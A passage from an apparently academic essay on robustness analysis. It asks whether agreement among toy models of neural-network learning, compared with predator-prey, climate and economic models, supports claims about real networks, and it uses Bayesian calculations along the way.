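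Theorists call this replacement Gaussian equivalence. Hu and Lu proved in 2020 that, for normally distributed inputs and a broad class of convex losses, it leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit where the numbers of inputs, features and examples all grow in proportion. The same year, Goldt and colleagues gave conditions for a similar replacement when another neural network generates the inputs. The replacement works because a prediction adds up thousands of weakly related features, and such sums are approximately normal whatever the distribution of each term.

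The conditions matter because the replacement removes all nonlinear information about the input from each feature. Suppose the correct label is x₁x₂, the product of two independent normal inputs. This product is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the inputs and with the noise z, so a model with the replaced features can never learn it. Real ReLU features can represent the product, so the two models can have equal errors only when there is too little data for the real features to learn it. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 products of pairs, and a few hundred examples are not enough to tell them apart. Once the number of examples grows like the square of the number of inputs, the real features can learn the product and the equivalence no longer holds.

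It can also fail when a few features contribute most of the prediction, because a sum dominated by a few terms need not be approximately normal. Training the first layer can also make it fail, since the weights then depend on the data and may align with the directions that determine the labels.

Photographs are a further difficulty. Refinetti and colleagues replaced the inputs instead of the features, and a network trained on normally distributed imitations of photographs soon fell behind one trained on the originals.

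For the location of the double descent peak, then, linear regression, random features and linearized networks amount to one model. The chain of results does not cover deep linear networks with small starting weights, whose kernel grows during training, or students whose hidden units specialize. It also does not show how far a real network is from the first link. Simon and colleagues report recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which starts from trained weights, comes close to linearized training, but also that linearized models often overestimate how much data a network needs.

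### Räz's general predator-prey model

Ecologists' standard example of robustness has the same problem. Räz showed that the predator-prey models Weisberg compared are special cases of

dx/dt = r x f(x) − p(x) y

dy/dt = p(x) y − m y

Here r is the basic growth rate of the prey, f(x) describes how their growth changes with their number, p(x) is the number of prey that each predator catches, and m is the death rate of the predators. In the original model, f is constant and p is proportional to x. A limit on the prey population makes f fall as x rises, and a limit on how much a predator can eat makes p level off.

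The Volterra principle follows from two assumptions: that f never rises with x, and that p always does. At equilibrium p(x) = m, and the ratio of predators to prey is

y/x = r f(x)/m

A poison lowers r and raises m. Because p rises with x, a higher m also means more prey at equilibrium, and more prey cannot raise f. The lower r and higher m both reduce the ratio, and any change in f reduces it further.

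The theorem is about the ratio of predators to prey rather than the number of predators, which resolves a puzzle from the model in which each predator can eat only a limited amount. In that model, a poison raised the equilibrium numbers of both species, but the ratio still fell from 1.05 to 0.80. Räz adds that the theorem describes equilibria, so it matters biologically only if the populations settle at the equilibrium or average out to it.

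The general model also showed that Weisberg and Reisman had stated the principle too broadly. They applied it to any pair of species in which predators reduce prey and prey support predators, but this condition places no limit on f. A small population of prey may grow faster per head as it becomes larger. If the poison lowers r by 10% and raises m by 10%, and f rises by 50% as a result, the ratio becomes 0.9 × 1.5/1.1 = 1.23 times its old value. The species still affect each other as Weisberg and Reisman require, but the principle fails. Comparing several models had not revealed this exception, because f never rose in the equations that Weisberg used.

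Räz concludes that Weisberg's models were not really independent. He recommends looking for one general model if several models use the same kind of mathematics, yield exactly the same statement and reach it by similar derivations. If nobody can find a common explanation, the agreement may be a coincidence. His example of a coincidence, from the philosopher Marc Lange, is that the thirteenth digit of both e and π is 9.

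The double descent peak meets all three of Räz's conditions. The general model is least squares with an arbitrary data matrix, and the noise term σ² Σₖ 1/dₖ² takes the place of his theorem. Finding this general model reduces the number of agreeing models to one, but theorists are better off because they know which property of the matrix to check.

The order in which networks learn is harder to unify. A general equation exists, because every differentiable network trained by gradient flow on squared error obeys

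df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. In lazy training Kₜ stays fixed, and in a deep linear network that starts small it grows. But the equation covers so much that it implies no particular order of learning. Räz got a theorem because two simple conditions on f and p were enough. A comparable result for networks would need conditions on how the kernel changes.

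### Alternating Gradient Flows

One recent framework supplies such conditions for a group of rich models. In 2025, Kunin and colleagues introduced Alternating Gradient Flows, a description of how two-layer networks learn from very small starting weights. At first all the hidden units are dormant, which means that their outputs are too small to affect the loss. Each dormant unit turns towards the direction that maximizes its utility,

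U(θ) = average over x of f(x; θ) · (y − f_active(x))

where f(x; θ) is the unit's own output and f_active is the output of the units that have already grown. A unit therefore has high utility if its output matches the error that remains. The unit grows as it turns, and once it is large enough it becomes active. The active units then adjust together until they have lowered the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and the dormant units start again.

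In a deep linear network, a unit with weights a and b that reads a mode of strength s has utility a·b·s. The product u = ab grows from its starting value u₀ roughly as u₀e^(2st/τ), so the unit becomes active at about time (τ/2s) ln(1/u₀). For s = 3 and u₀ = 0.001, this estimate is 1.15τ, and the exact half-learning time is 1.33τ. For u₀ = 0.000001, the estimate is 2.30τ and the exact time is 2.49τ. The relative gap shrinks from 14% to 7% because the approximation becomes accurate as the starting weights approach zero.

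Kunin and colleagues applied the same procedure to attention-only linear transformers, which learn the principal components of their inputs one at a time. They also applied it to networks with a squared activation function that are trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and learn wave-like features in decreasing order of strength. For diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, they proved that the procedure's description of learning matches gradient flow as the starting weights approach zero. For the other cases, they compared its predictions with experiments.

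Within this group, a plateau followed by a sudden drop counts as one result, much like the Volterra principle in Räz's models. Every model in the group starts from tiny weights, and each unit's growth depends on its own size. Kernel models are outside the group because their features do not change. The sigmoidal teacher-student network of Goldt and colleagues is also outside it, because its plateau comes from the symmetry between its hidden units. The sudden drop in that network is therefore better evidence that the behaviour is widespread than a drop in another linear network would be.

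### Whether the models' errors are related

Two pieces of evidence can each support a hypothesis but together count against it, even if they share few assumptions. Stegenga and Menon show this with an invented murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood, and the tests of the hair and the blood share no important assumptions. Each trait is found in 60% of the suspects from La Jolla and 40% of the others, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

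The remedy that Stegenga and Menon propose is conditional probabilistic independence. Two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂ have it, relative to a hypothesis H, if

Pr(H | E₁) > Pr(H)  and  Pr(H | E₂) > Pr(H)

Pr(E₁ and E₂ | H) = Pr(E₁ | H) × Pr(E₂ | H)

Pr(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = Pr(E₁ | not H) × Pr(E₂ | not H)

Two pieces of evidence together always support a hypothesis more than either does alone if each supports it and if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece tells us nothing about the other.

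Let H be the claim that real networks show some effect. Suppose that kernel regression would show the effect with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Starting from even odds, finding the effect in kernel regression raises the probability of H to 80%. Finding it in a second model that is equally reliable and meets the conditions would raise the probability to 94%. But if the second model is a very wide lazy network, the chain of results already guarantees that it will show the same effect, so finding it there leaves the probability at 80%.

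Most pairs of toy models lie between these extremes. Schupbach argues that many standard robustness analyses do not meet such conditions, and that in some of them clearly diverse methods may not come close. If H is false, the models must agree for some other reason, and that reason often applies to several of them. For example, if small starting weights cause a plateau that real networks lack, finding the plateau in a deep linear network makes it more likely that a linear transformer will show it too. Schupbach raises the same objection to Wimsatt's proposal that models should fail independently, which Kuorikoski and colleagues adopted for economic models. Stegenga and Menon reply that their conditions still describe one kind of independent evidence well. They concede that the conditions are hard to check, and that meeting them guarantees only some increase in support.

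A standard formula gives a sense of how quickly overlap reduces the value of more models. If n estimates have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then the average of the estimates has an error variance of

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If n estimates have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average has the same variance as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number stays below 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

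The formula assumes that the models estimate the same number, that their errors are equally correlated, and that the errors average out to zero. Toy models are usually used to answer a different kind of question, such as whether a plateau appears at all. If a shared assumption shifts every model's result in the same direction, averaging will not remove the shift. The correlation also depends on the result, so no single number describes how independent two models are. For the location of the double descent peak, the correlation is close to 1 among the three least-squares models, but a kernel model and a deep linear network can learn the same two components in opposite orders.

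### How climate scientists measure dependence

Climate scientists have more experience with this problem, because research centres reuse one another's code. In 2011, Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by the similarity of their simulated climates and drew a family tree. Models from the same institution tended to appear close together, as did models from different institutions that used versions of the same atmospheric component. In 2018, Boé counted the components that models share, such as the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice. The more components two models shared, the closer their results were, and even one shared component usually made the results noticeably more similar.

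Others, including Bishop and Abramowitz, measure how strongly the models' errors relative to observations correlate with each other. In a 2019 review, Abramowitz and colleagues discuss using these measurements either to give duplicated models less weight or to choose a less redundant subset. They stress that the weights or subset need testing on data that wasn't used to choose them.

Theorists of learning could copy the second method. They could use several toy models to predict the test errors of many real networks, then calculate the correlations between the models' prediction errors. This would only work for models that predict numbers for real tasks, as kernel regression and the extended teacher-student model of Loureiro and colleagues do. Most results about plateaus or the order of learning are not numerical predictions for real tasks.

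Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, questions whether overall dissimilarity is the right thing to measure. Two climate models that are mostly alike but treat clouds differently may cover more of the uncertainty that matters than two models that differ everywhere else. Similarly, changing only the starting weights of the network f(x) = abx can turn lazy training into rich training. Random features and linearized networks look much less alike, yet the difference between them does not change the location of the peak.

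### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach develops an account of diversity that fits such cases. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from a wildflower jiggling in water. He suspected that their unusual shape was the cause, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then considered a vital force in living matter, and ruled it out when he saw the same motion in powdered minerals. The experiments had almost everything in common, including the water, but each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

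On this account, a new way of detecting a result adds to the diversity of the evidence if the favoured explanation leads us to expect the result and a remaining rival leads us to expect its absence. The more plausible the rival was, the more the favoured explanation gains when the rival is eliminated. Suppose the favoured explanation has a probability of 50%, a rival has 30%, and all other explanations share 20%. If a new experiment eliminates the rival and fits the remaining explanations equally well, the favoured explanation rises to 0.5/0.7, or 71%. If the rival had started at only 3%, and the others at 47%, the favoured explanation would rise to just under 52%.

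Several comparisons between toy models work in this way:

| Result | Rival explanation | Change that tests it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error peaks at the interpolation threshold | The features never change | Train all the weights of ResNets and small networks | The peak remains in many cases, especially with noisy labels |
| Deep linear networks learn in stages | The activation function is linear | Use leaky ReLU units | The stages remain, but overfitting starts earlier |
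| Deep linear networks learn after a plateau | The starting weights are small | Start with much larger weights | The plateau disappears |
| Extra hidden units add error | One layer is frozen | Train both layers | The penalty disappears |

In the last two rows, the rival explanation was correct. These failures are as informative as the successes because they reveal an assumption the result depends on. The table does not include the change from random features to a linearized network. Both models have fixed features, so this change cannot rule out the rival explanation that matters most for real networks.

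The table also shows why two nearly identical models can be useful. The linear and leaky ReLU students of Lampinen and Ganguli fail badly on a test of shared assumptions, but they pass Schupbach's test for this one rival explanation.

### Harris's objection

Harris accepts Schupbach's account for experiments such as Brown's but rejects it for many comparisons between models. Brown's observations and the explanation physicists eventually confirmed were both about the real world. Agreement between two toy models is a fact about the models, and the claim that real networks show the same effect cannot explain it, because a toy model's results follow from its equations, whatever real networks do.

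For two models' agreement to support an effect, Harris argues, the favoured hypothesis must be that the effect is real and that both models can detect it other than by luck. This creates a problem if the models make incompatible assumptions about the same system. For example, features never change in a linearized network but do change in a deep linear network. A theorist who thinks that changing features affect the result must conclude that at most one of the models is adequate, so the favoured hypothesis is impossible. A theorist who thinks that this change is irrelevant already expects the models to agree, so the agreement has no rival explanation to rule out.

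Harris adds that being unsure between these two views does not help, since neither provides both a possible hypothesis and a possible rival. This step is open to doubt, because an undecided theorist can assign some probability to each view and so regard both the hypothesis and the rival as possible. Suppose a theorist gives 30% to the view that the difference is irrelevant and both models are adequate, 30% to the view that it is irrelevant and both are inadequate, and 40% to the view that it matters. Suppose also that the models would disagree in half of that 40%. If they turn out to agree, the probability that both are adequate rises from 30% to 37.5%.

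However, the probability that both are inadequate rises by the same amount. Agreement in this example shows that the difference between the models matters less than the theorist feared, but not that either model resembles a real network. Harris's conclusion is therefore too strong, but her distinction between the models and the world still holds.

She also points out that agreement among models could matter even without an explanation for it. If a detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, each additional person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the witness names that suspect. Similarly, adding models may make it more likely that at least one of them is adequate. But this works only if theorists have some idea of which models could be adequate and have sampled them well. Five models with fixed features would be a poor sample, because they all leave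 out feature learning.

Small transformers trained on artificial data look like the best candidates for widening the sample. Unlike the solvable models, they use neither squared error nor normally distributed inputs, and no known reduction turns them into linear regression. But they differ from those models in so many ways that agreement between the two does not rule out any particular rival explanation. Harris reports that the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin makes the same complaint about climate models. A theorist who wants both to widen the sample and to rule out particular explanations has to build the models in between, for example by training a linear transformer on normally distributed data before adding log loss and an invented language.

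## Whether agreement among false models is evidence

Suppose theorists do build the models in between, each new model rules out a rival explanation, and all of them still give the same result. Every model is false, as the theorists knew from the start. Philosophers disagree about whether such agreement is evidence, partly because they differ on what it would be evidence for.

### The no-coincidence argument

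The best-known case for treating agreement among false models as evidence is *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), by the philosophers of economics Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni. They defend economists' habit of replacing one unrealistic assumption with another and deriving the same result again. They sort a model's assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the causal mechanism that the modeller wants to study. Galilean assumptions leave out a factor that may also have an effect, as Galileo left out air resistance. Tractability assumptions serve only to make the mathematics solvable.

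One of their examples is the finding that industry clusters in one place when economies of scale are high, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. Some models make transport costs proportional to distance, while others treat goods as icebergs, a fraction of which melts on the way. Both formulas realistically assume that costs rise with distance, but are otherwise false. Since clustering follows either way, it presumably doesn't depend on the false part of either formula.

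The same reasoning applies to networks that learn after a long plateau. Deep linear networks, linear transformers and networks with a squared activation function all do this if training starts from tiny weights and each unit grows faster as it gets larger. With that as the core C, and the plateau followed by a sudden drop in error as the result R, the argument runs:

1. Several models each yield R.
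2. The models share the core C and differ in their auxiliary assumptions.
3. If R came from the auxiliary assumptions, it would be unlikely for such different ones all to yield it.
4. So R probably comes from C.

The auxiliary assumptions here are those made for tractability. Kuorikoski and colleagues hold the Galilean assumptions fixed because they see no harm in a result that fails when the modeller restores a missing factor. The modeller then learns that the factor matters.

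The conclusion may mean that C yields R in the models, or that C yields R in real networks unless something interferes. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, objects that Kuorikoski and colleagues move from the first claim to the second without justifying the step. Neither claim implies that R holds in real networks. A ResNet that starts from ordinary weights may learn without a plateau, and both claims could still be true, because the network would lack the core.

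### Whether a derivation can count as evidence

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized Levins' strategy in 1993, arguing that a derivation is not an observation. Suppose a researcher has measured a learning curve E in a real network, and we would expect E if R were true. The probability of E given R does not depend on how many models yield R, so deriving R from another model does not make E stronger evidence for R. The economist Robert Sugden similarly objected that robustness analysis only compares models with each other.

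Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, agree that no amount of modelling can replace data, and say they never claimed otherwise. Their claim is about the reasoning from a modeller's assumptions to a conclusion. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, had answered Sugden in the same way, describing models as aids to inference and robustness analysis as a check on the reliability of that inference. Similarly, an engineer who repeats a bridge calculation by a second method learns nothing new about the steel, but has better reason to trust the answer.

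This reply works for the claim that R follows from C, but it doesn't directly support the claim that R holds in real networks.

Orzack and Sober also argued that agreement establishes a result only if one of the models is true. If theorists know that a set contains a true model, and every model in it yields R, then R is true. If they know that all the models are false, as toy models of learning always are, it is unclear why agreement should matter. Nancy Cartwright had raised a similar difficulty about econometrics in 1991. Kuorikoski and colleagues read her as assuming that everything a model represents has one correct description, which makes results from other descriptions irrelevant.

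Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that this standard would rule out every model. Someone who calculates an orbit with a gravitational constant of 6.65 instead of 6.67 (times 10⁻¹¹) makes a false assumption but still represents gravity. Similarly, gradient flow treats training as continuous, although computers train real networks in finite steps, and it can still be a close approximation. In linear regression along a direction with variance λ, with a learning rate η such that ηλ = 0.01, 100 steps of gradient descent reduce the error to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6% of its starting value. Gradient flow gives e⁻¹, or 36.8%.

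So a false assumption can be harmless, and requiring a true model is too strict. However, theorists know that gradient flow is harmless here because they can calculate the error it introduces. They have no such calculation for whitened inputs, and Goldt and colleagues found that freezing a layer was harmful. A weaker version of Orzack and Sober's worry therefore still holds, which is that theorists need to know which false assumptions matter.

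### Assumptions that no model drops

In 2011 the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected to the claim that the models differ in their auxiliary assumptions. They argued that robustness analysis replaces only some of the false assumptions, and that the replacements are not independent because they usually come from the same standard set of modeling tools.

One of their examples is a theorem in economics that different types of auction bring the seller the same expected revenue. The theorem still holds under many changes of assumptions, but it fails if the bidders' information, and so the value they put on the goods, is not independent. Another example is Henry Horn's model of how the mix of trees in a forest changes over time. Horn showed that a result did not depend on the assumption that a new tree replaces each dead one immediately, but he kept other false assumptions.

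Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that confidence comes in degrees and that Horn's single check was never enough. They see robustness analysis as the work of a whole field over many years. The auction theorem links a result to assumptions that economists know to be false, so its robustness in other respects gives no reason to expect equal revenues in real auctions. They add that such theorems are often useful as baselines. The Hardy–Weinberg theorem in genetics describes a population without selection or chance, and biologists use it to study their effects. Chizat and colleagues used linearized networks similarly, to measure how far ordinary training outperforms lazy training.

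Odenbaugh and Alexandrova regard robust results as templates for hypotheses, of the form "in some situations, feature F causes behaviour B". A scientist has to fill in the situation and test the hypothesis before the hypothesis explains anything. Kuorikoski and colleagues object that if the template had no causal content, filling in the details could not supply any. On either view, the next step for a theorist of learning is to enlarge the starting weights of a real network and see whether its plateau shrinks. The two sides disagree about how confident the theorist should be before running the experiment.

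Kuorikoski and colleagues hold Galilean assumptions fixed, which raises a harder problem. Harris points out that a predator's unlimited appetite is arguably a Galilean assumption, since it leaves out the effect of being full. A theorem that holds only for such predators does not describe any real animal, however many formulas ecologists try for everything else. Infinite width raises the same problem in learning theory. It removes the random differences between networks, which looks like Galileo's removal of air resistance, but in the standard scaling it also stops the features from changing. A theorem that needs infinite width may therefore not describe any network that learns features, even if it holds for every activation function.

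### Whether the agreement would otherwise be a coincidence

Harris compares models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to be wrong in the same way. If the person really weighs 300 pounds, that explains the agreement, because the weight causes the readings. Real networks do not cause the results of toy models. The models' shared core could explain why they agree, but that explanation concerns only the models, not real networks.

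Kuorikoski and colleagues ask for a kind of probabilistic independence rather than a causal link of this kind. If R is correct, the chance of deriving it with one set of auxiliary assumptions should not depend on whether it follows from another set. Modellers should have no reason to think that if one false assumption distorts the result in a certain way, another will too.

Harris argues that models with a shared core cannot meet this condition. A theorist who knows that real networks go through plateaus, but not why, might derive a plateau in a deep linear network with tiny starting weights. That derivation is a good reason to expect a plateau in the next model with tiny starting weights, so the two derivations are not independent. The dependence comes from the shared core, which the robustness argument requires. This objection goes further than Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's complaint that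 modellers use too few tools, because better tools would not remove the dependence.

Harris also proposes repairing the condition by supposing that C yields R in the real world, rather than that R is correct. Someone who knew this would already expect every model with the core C to show R, so deriving R in the first model would do little to change what they expect from the second. Harris still thinks, for two reasons, that few sets of models satisfy the repaired condition.

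Models usually share auxiliary assumptions as well as a core. The networks in the plateau example all use squared error, so a derivation in one shows that squared error does not prevent the plateau, which makes a plateau in the others more likely. Models may also contradict each other. Suppose that at most one of two formulas for how predators catch prey can be adequate. If a model with one formula gives the result that real animals show, that is some reason to think that formula is the adequate one, and so that a model with the other formula is less likely to give the same result.

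The second reason has less force for some features of networks than for animals. No single activation function is correct, because engineers use ReLU in some networks and smoother functions in others. A plateau in a ReLU model is no reason to doubt that a model with a smoother function will have one. The reason has more force for assumptions about data. Photographs have one distribution, so normally distributed inputs and inputs set by coin tosses cannot both describe it well.

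Kuorikoski and colleagues rely on a proof by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which also assumes that an unreliable instrument gives random readings. If unreliable instruments instead measure some other quantity accurately, they will agree with one another and still be wrong about the quantity of interest. The three least-squares models of double descent agree for this kind of reason.

Independence therefore fails in most cases, as Harris says. But dependence between two pieces of evidence usually only reduces their combined value, so the next question is how much is left.

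### How much several agreements are worth

Take the claim that C yields R in real networks, and give it a probability of 0.5 to begin with. Suppose that a toy model with the core C shows R with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The second number is above zero because an auxiliary assumption may produce R by itself. If one model shows R, Bayes' theorem gives the claim a probability of

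(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69

Three independent models all show R with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 if the claim is true and 0.4³ = 0.064 if it is false. The probability of the claim therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.729/0.793, or about 0.92.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the three models are really one model in different notation. In that case they show R together with probability 0.9 or 0.4, as a single model would. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

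claim true: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.8145

claim false: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.064 = 0.232

The probability of the claim is then 0.8145/1.0465, or 0.78. Three models of doubtful independence are worth less than two that are certainly independent, which would give 0.84. More models do not make up the difference:

| Models that show R, with no exceptions | Probability of the claim if the models are independent | Probability if there is an even chance that they are one model |
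|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 20 | above 0.99 | 0.72 |

In the last column, support for the claim peaks at four models and then falls. Even if the claim were true, independent models would each miss R one time in ten, so twenty of them would all show it only 12% of the time. That result is much more likely if the twenty are effectively one model. Seeing it raises the probability of this from 50% to 91%, and in that case the twenty results count as only one.

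Casini and Landes (2022) found in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis* that adding a model can lower support in a more general setting. Their example is from finance, where large price changes tend to follow other large ones, and extreme changes are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Economists reproduced these patterns with two different simulations. One treats traders like particles that switch between states, and the other treats their trading rules like genes under natural selection. In both, the traders differ from one another, whereas standard models assume they are all alike and rational. Casini and Landes ask whether the two simulations together support the claim that differences between traders are necessary for the patterns.

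They reply to Odenbaugh and Alexandrova that the simulations can support the claim even if they share some false assumptions. If each new simulation is likelier to reproduce the patterns when the claim is true, whether or not the shared assumptions are realistic, enough simulations will bring the probability of the claim as close to 1 as one likes. Support can fall when a second success mainly raises the probability that a shared assumption is producing the patterns. The values in the last column of the table fall for a similar reason. If the models are all the same model, those after the first add no information, so the probability of the claim is not guaranteed to approach 1.

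Casini and Landes also describe cases in which testing one model twice supports a claim more than testing two different models, because repeated success raises confidence in that model's auxiliary assumptions. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), Lehtinen rejects this for models because deriving the same result twice from the same assumptions shows nothing new. This objection is right about proofs, but in one of their cases Casini and Landes compare a single model with two different stretches of price data, so the second test adds observations.

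All these figures depend on the chance that a model shows R when the claim is false. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.4, three independent agreements would raise the probability only from 0.5 to 0.59. Nobody has measured this chance for toy models of learning. Sigmoidal student networks show a plateau that comes from the symmetry of their hidden units and not from tiny starting weights, which is some reason not to set the chance low.

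### Learning what follows from one's own assumptions

The calculation treats "this model shows R" as something a theorist finds out. In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected that it isn't the kind of fact that can change a probability. That a deep linear network with tiny starting weights goes through a plateau is a mathematical truth. Standard probability theory gives every such truth a probability of 1, and learning something that already has probability 1 changes nothing:

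Pr(claim | derivation) = Pr(derivation | claim) × Pr(claim) / Pr(derivation) = 1 × Pr(claim) / 1

The 0.9 and 0.4 in the example should both have been 1. Training a small transformer with fixed random numbers does not avoid the problem, because the outcome follows from the program, so an ideal reasoner would know it in advance.

Real theorists are not ideal reasoners. Someone who has never calculated the millionth digit of π can reasonably give even odds that it is even, although the answer is a mathematical truth. Lehtinen defends robustness analysis on this basis, with two rules for people who do not yet know what follows from their assumptions. The rules concern the probability that a result needs a given assumption:

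- If theorists derive R from a new set of assumptions that includes X, the probability that R needs X goes up.
- If they derive R without X, that probability goes down, and it falls to zero if X was one of the assumptions in the earlier derivations.

Volterra derived his principle from a core and several auxiliary assumptions, one of which was that prey cannot hide. Ecologists later derived it for prey that can hide. Under the second rule, the principle does not depend on the assumption about hiding. Under the first, the new derivation supports the core, but also every other assumption that the two derivations share, including the false ones. Similarly, a network with a squared activation function shows that the plateau does not depend on a linear activation function. Under the first rule, it also supports the assumptions of tiny starting weights and squared error.

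Lehtinen adds two conditions. Theorists must not already know that one assumption produces R by itself, and they must have had real doubts about at least one of the assumptions they drop. For example, replacing normal inputs with others of the same variances and correlations would add nothing to a result about deep linear networks, because these networks depend only on those properties of their inputs. Dropping an assumption adds the most support when theorists had strongly suspected that it produced the result. Lehtinen differs here from Schupbach, whose proof, as Lehtinen reads it, works only if theorists were already almost certain that the next model would agree.

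The rules also keep irrelevant assumptions from gaining support. If we add the assumption that the moon is made of green cheese to a derivation of R, we can still derive R, but the assumption gains no support because R follows without it.

Lehtinen's second rule can give the wrong answer when a result has more than one sufficient cause. In the experiments of Rubruck and colleagues, either bias terms or similar-looking images were enough to make networks learn the average answer first. A theorist who had seen only the convolutional networks, which still did this without bias terms, would have concluded by this rule that bias terms are irrelevant, which is false for the linear networks. Lehtinen allows for such cases when the other cause lies outside the models. For example, Thomas Schelling showed that mild preferences about neighbours are enough to segregate a simulated city, but this does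 not rule out racist city planning as a cause of segregation in real cities. When both causes lie within the set of models, theorists have to remove them together as well as one at a time.

The reply to McLoone and colleagues successfully explains how a derivation can rationally change a theorist's mind about whether C yields R. Lehtinen calls this non-empirical confirmation, but agrees that it is not yet evidence about the world.

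### From "C yields R" to "R is true"

Confidence that C yields R passes only partly to R itself. For a given real network, R also depends on whether the core is present and undisturbed. Write h for the probability that C yields R in real networks, c for the probability that the core is present without interference, and r for the probability that R arises in some other way. If h and c are independent, then

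Pr(R) = hc + (1 − hc)r

With c = 0.5 and r = 0.2, three independent agreements raise h from 0.5 to 0.92 but raise the probability of R only from 0.40 to 0.57. If the researcher finds that the starting weights are not small, c drops to almost zero, and the probability of R falls to about 0.2 however many toy models agree.

Lehtinen argues that confirming one of a model's results can support another that nobody has tested, provided both depend on the same core assumptions. Climate scientists, for example, check their models against past temperatures to justify trusting the models' projections. If models that treat clouds and ice differently all match the past temperatures, that is a reason to credit the physics of carbon dioxide they share. The projections then gain some support too, if they depend on the same physics.

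Theorists of learning could have reasoned this way about double descent. In linear models, the amplified noise that causes the peak also makes averaging several models most useful near the threshold. If researchers had measured the peak in ResNets but had never averaged any, the peak would have been some evidence that averaging ResNets would also help most near the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it does.

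Lehtinen requires both results to be robust. If only the peak holds when the assumptions change, the prediction about averaging may come from an assumption unrelated to the peak, and the measured peak would then be little evidence for that prediction. Evidence for an assumption also stops supporting a result once theorists have shown that the result does not need the assumption. For example, finding that a dataset has normally distributed inputs would be no reason to expect a peak, because the peak does not need them.

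Lehtinen defends only the view that agreement among models raises the probability of a claim, not that it makes that probability high. Some of the disagreement with critics comes from this difference. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova are right that agreement cannot establish a result while every model still contains false assumptions, and Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that robustness does not guarantee truth.

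### Models chosen because they agree

All the calculations so far assume that each model had a fair chance of producing a different result. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova suspect that modellers choose their assumptions to obtain the result they want. If a theorist keeps adjusting a model until a plateau appears, the model will show a plateau with the same probability, close to 1, whether or not C yields R in real networks, so the plateau does not change the probability of the claim. Casini and Landes reach the same conclusion about simulations with auxiliary assumptions designed to match the data.

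Selection can also happen after the work is done. Suppose that theorists try ten independent models, with the same chances of 0.9 and 0.4 as before, and publish only those that show R. A reader sees three papers that agree. At least three of the ten models will almost certainly show R if the claim is true, but the probability is still 0.83 if it is false. The three papers raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to only 0.55, compared with 0.92 if there had been no selection. If the reader learned that the other seven models had failed to show R, the probability would drop to about 1 in 25,000.

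Kuorikoski and colleagues say they don't know whether modellers favour robust results, but would bet on the opposite, because researchers gain from showing that a rival's result is fragile. Learning theory gives them some support. Theorists published the finding that size carries a penalty in networks with a frozen layer, and Goldt and colleagues later published a result in which the penalty disappeared. But rivals tend to attack prominent results, and a failed attempt to reproduce a minor effect in one more toy model may never be published.

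In learning theory, researchers often observe an effect in real networks first and then look for a toy model that has it. Such a model may still explain the effect, but its agreement with real networks doesn't test it, because researchers chose it to agree. Opper described the peak in double descent decades before anyone measured it in a ResNet, so he cannot have chosen his model to match one. The finding that the largest models do best is less secure, because Hastie and colleagues had to modify the simplest linear regression to obtain it, a year after Belkin and colleagues had drawn attention to the curve. Hastie and colleagues reported the simple model's failure alongside the successes, so readers can see that the result depends on the modifications. Readers who had seen only the successful variants would have counted them as several models in agreement.

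## Agreement among small transformers trained on synthetic languages and tasks

Theorists have no equations to solve for small transformers trained on artificial data, so they test by experiment whether these models agree. The results depend on the models' assumptions, but also on how long the models were trained and how theorists measured the pattern they were comparing.

Researchers can train transformers of many widths and depths on one task to check that a result doesn't depend on a particular width or depth, but a result that appears in all of them may still depend on the task. They can also test one transformer on several tasks to check that the result doesn't depend on a single task, but it may still depend on the transformer or on something the tasks have in common.

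In-context learning, the ability to solve a new task from examples in the prompt, is a good test case because researchers have studied it in several artificial settings. For example, if a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a large language model will usually translate the fourth, although its weights have not changed. In the artificial settings, researchers choose the training tasks, so they know whether a network was trained on a given task.

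### Linear regression in the prompt

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples of the form y = w·x + noise. The eight-component vector w stayed the same within a sequence, and the network had to predict each y from the examples before it. Each w in training came from a fixed list of M vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution. The researchers then tested the network on new vectors from the same distribution.

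A network can solve this problem in two ways. A memorizing strategy stores the list and averages its vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt:

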